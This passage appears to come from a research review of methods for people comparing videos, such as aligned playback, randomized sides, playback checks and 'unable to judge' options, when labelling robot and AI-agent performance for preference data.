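In *VideoDiff*, Li and colleagues (2025) saw that some video editors had difficulty remembering the differences between videos and watching several at once. The editors were comparing cuts of the same footage, not the behaviour of agents. In a preliminary study, eight professionals each compared three versions of a video, and seven took notes to remember the differences. One watched just the three introductions first, because short segments were easier to remember and compare. In the main experiment, two of the 12 participants tried playing several versions at once but struggled because the same scene came up at different times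 in each version.

The VideoDiff display lines up the versions and marks their differences on timelines and transcripts. Participants used it to answer questions about ten versions, such as which ones showed a pair of scissors. They took an average of 38 seconds per question, compared with 74 seconds on a display with a standard player. Their average accuracy across the ten questions was 93%, compared with 66% on the standard display. They also rated the work as less mentally demanding, at 2.8 out of 7 instead of 4.3.

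These figures probably overstate how much alignment could help people rate agents. The questions had factual answers that people could find by searching, while a rater choosing between two robots has to judge the whole performance. Raters comparing short clips also watch only two videos rather than ten. Five participants missed an object that appeared too briefly to show up in the timeline's thumbnails, and raters could miss a robot's brief collision in the same way.

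Alignment may still help with longer robot videos. If one arm grasps a can after two seconds and another after five, playing the videos from the start never shows the two grasps together. Starting both at the moment of the grasp would solve that but hide which arm was faster. Wang and colleagues reduced the load on memory in another way, by showing the two final frames enlarged next to each other after both videos had played side by side. Their raters had to decide whether two camera routes ended in the same place. Kappa was 0.83, but there was no comparison group without the enlarged frames.

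Neither Wolfert and colleagues nor Huh and colleagues tested the order of play on its own. A test would need to show the same pairs both ways, with the same question and the same chance to replay them. The result would probably depend on clip length. Raters can watch a looping 1.5-second clip several times and look at each side in turn, so neither attention nor memory should be a serious limit. Watching an 8-second video a second time takes much longer.

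### Playback checks, random sides and "unable to judge"

Recent studies add controls against careless answers. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare simulations that AI systems had built from videos of robots and people handling objects. The table compares this study with the part of Wang and colleagues' study in which raters chose between two videos.

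| | Tang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 12 authors and company employees | 10 paid assistants, none of them authors |
| Question | Which simulation is more faithful to the real video? | In which video does the scene keep its shape better? |
| Playback before answering | At least 90% of each video | One full playback |
| Possible answers | A, B, equivalent, both poor, unable to judge | One of the two videos |
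| Inter-rater agreement | All three raters agreed on 31 of 81 pairs | Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 |
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 8 of 12 | 56 of 60 |

Both studies also hid which system had made each video, so the large difference in consistency has more to do with the questions and the pairs. Wang and colleagues asked about one property and chose pairs in which their own measure of deformation differed at least twofold. Tang and colleagues asked for an overall judgement that combined layout, motion and physical plausibility. Their raters were unanimous on 38% of pairs. Random answers would have produced unanimity on about 11%, since "A", "B" and ties (including "both poor") each made up about a third of the valid answers.

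Raters chose "both poor" in 68 of 249 answers (27%) and "unable to judge" in only 6. All six came from two pairs in which neither AI system had produced a working simulation. Unlike an ordinary tie, "both poor" shows that neither side was good. Tang and colleagues nevertheless counted it the same way as a tie in their ranking, as half a win for each side. A reward model trained on labels merged this way would lose the distinction, which ratings preserve.

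Randomizing which side each system appears on keeps a rater's preference for one side from favoring either system, even if it doesn't make raters more careful. Suppose two systems are equally good, but raters press "left" without looking on 10% of pairs. A system that is always on the left wins 55% of the time. With random sides, each system wins half the time, although the careless answers still add noise. Repeating pairs with the sides swapped can also reveal careless raters, because someone who always presses "left" will contradict their earlier answer on every repeated pair.

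Neither 2026 study tested its controls by leaving them out for some raters, so their agreement figures don't show that the controls improved the labels. Wolfert and colleagues likewise excluded 30 of their 130 participants for failing attention checks, but didn't report how those participants' answers compared with the rest. The evidence for training and screening is better, since both brought crowd labels closer to expert answers in the driving test by Yuan and colleagues. The support for an "unable to judge" option is indirect. In the *B-Pref* tests with synthetic raters, skipped pairs did less harm than wrong answers.

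The case for compulsory playback is weaker. Tang and colleagues point out that their check shows only that a video played, not that anyone paid attention. Compulsory playback also slows raters down on easy pairs. If two 8-second clips play together and raters must play 90% of each, they wait 7.2 seconds even when one robot falls in the first second and cannot get up.
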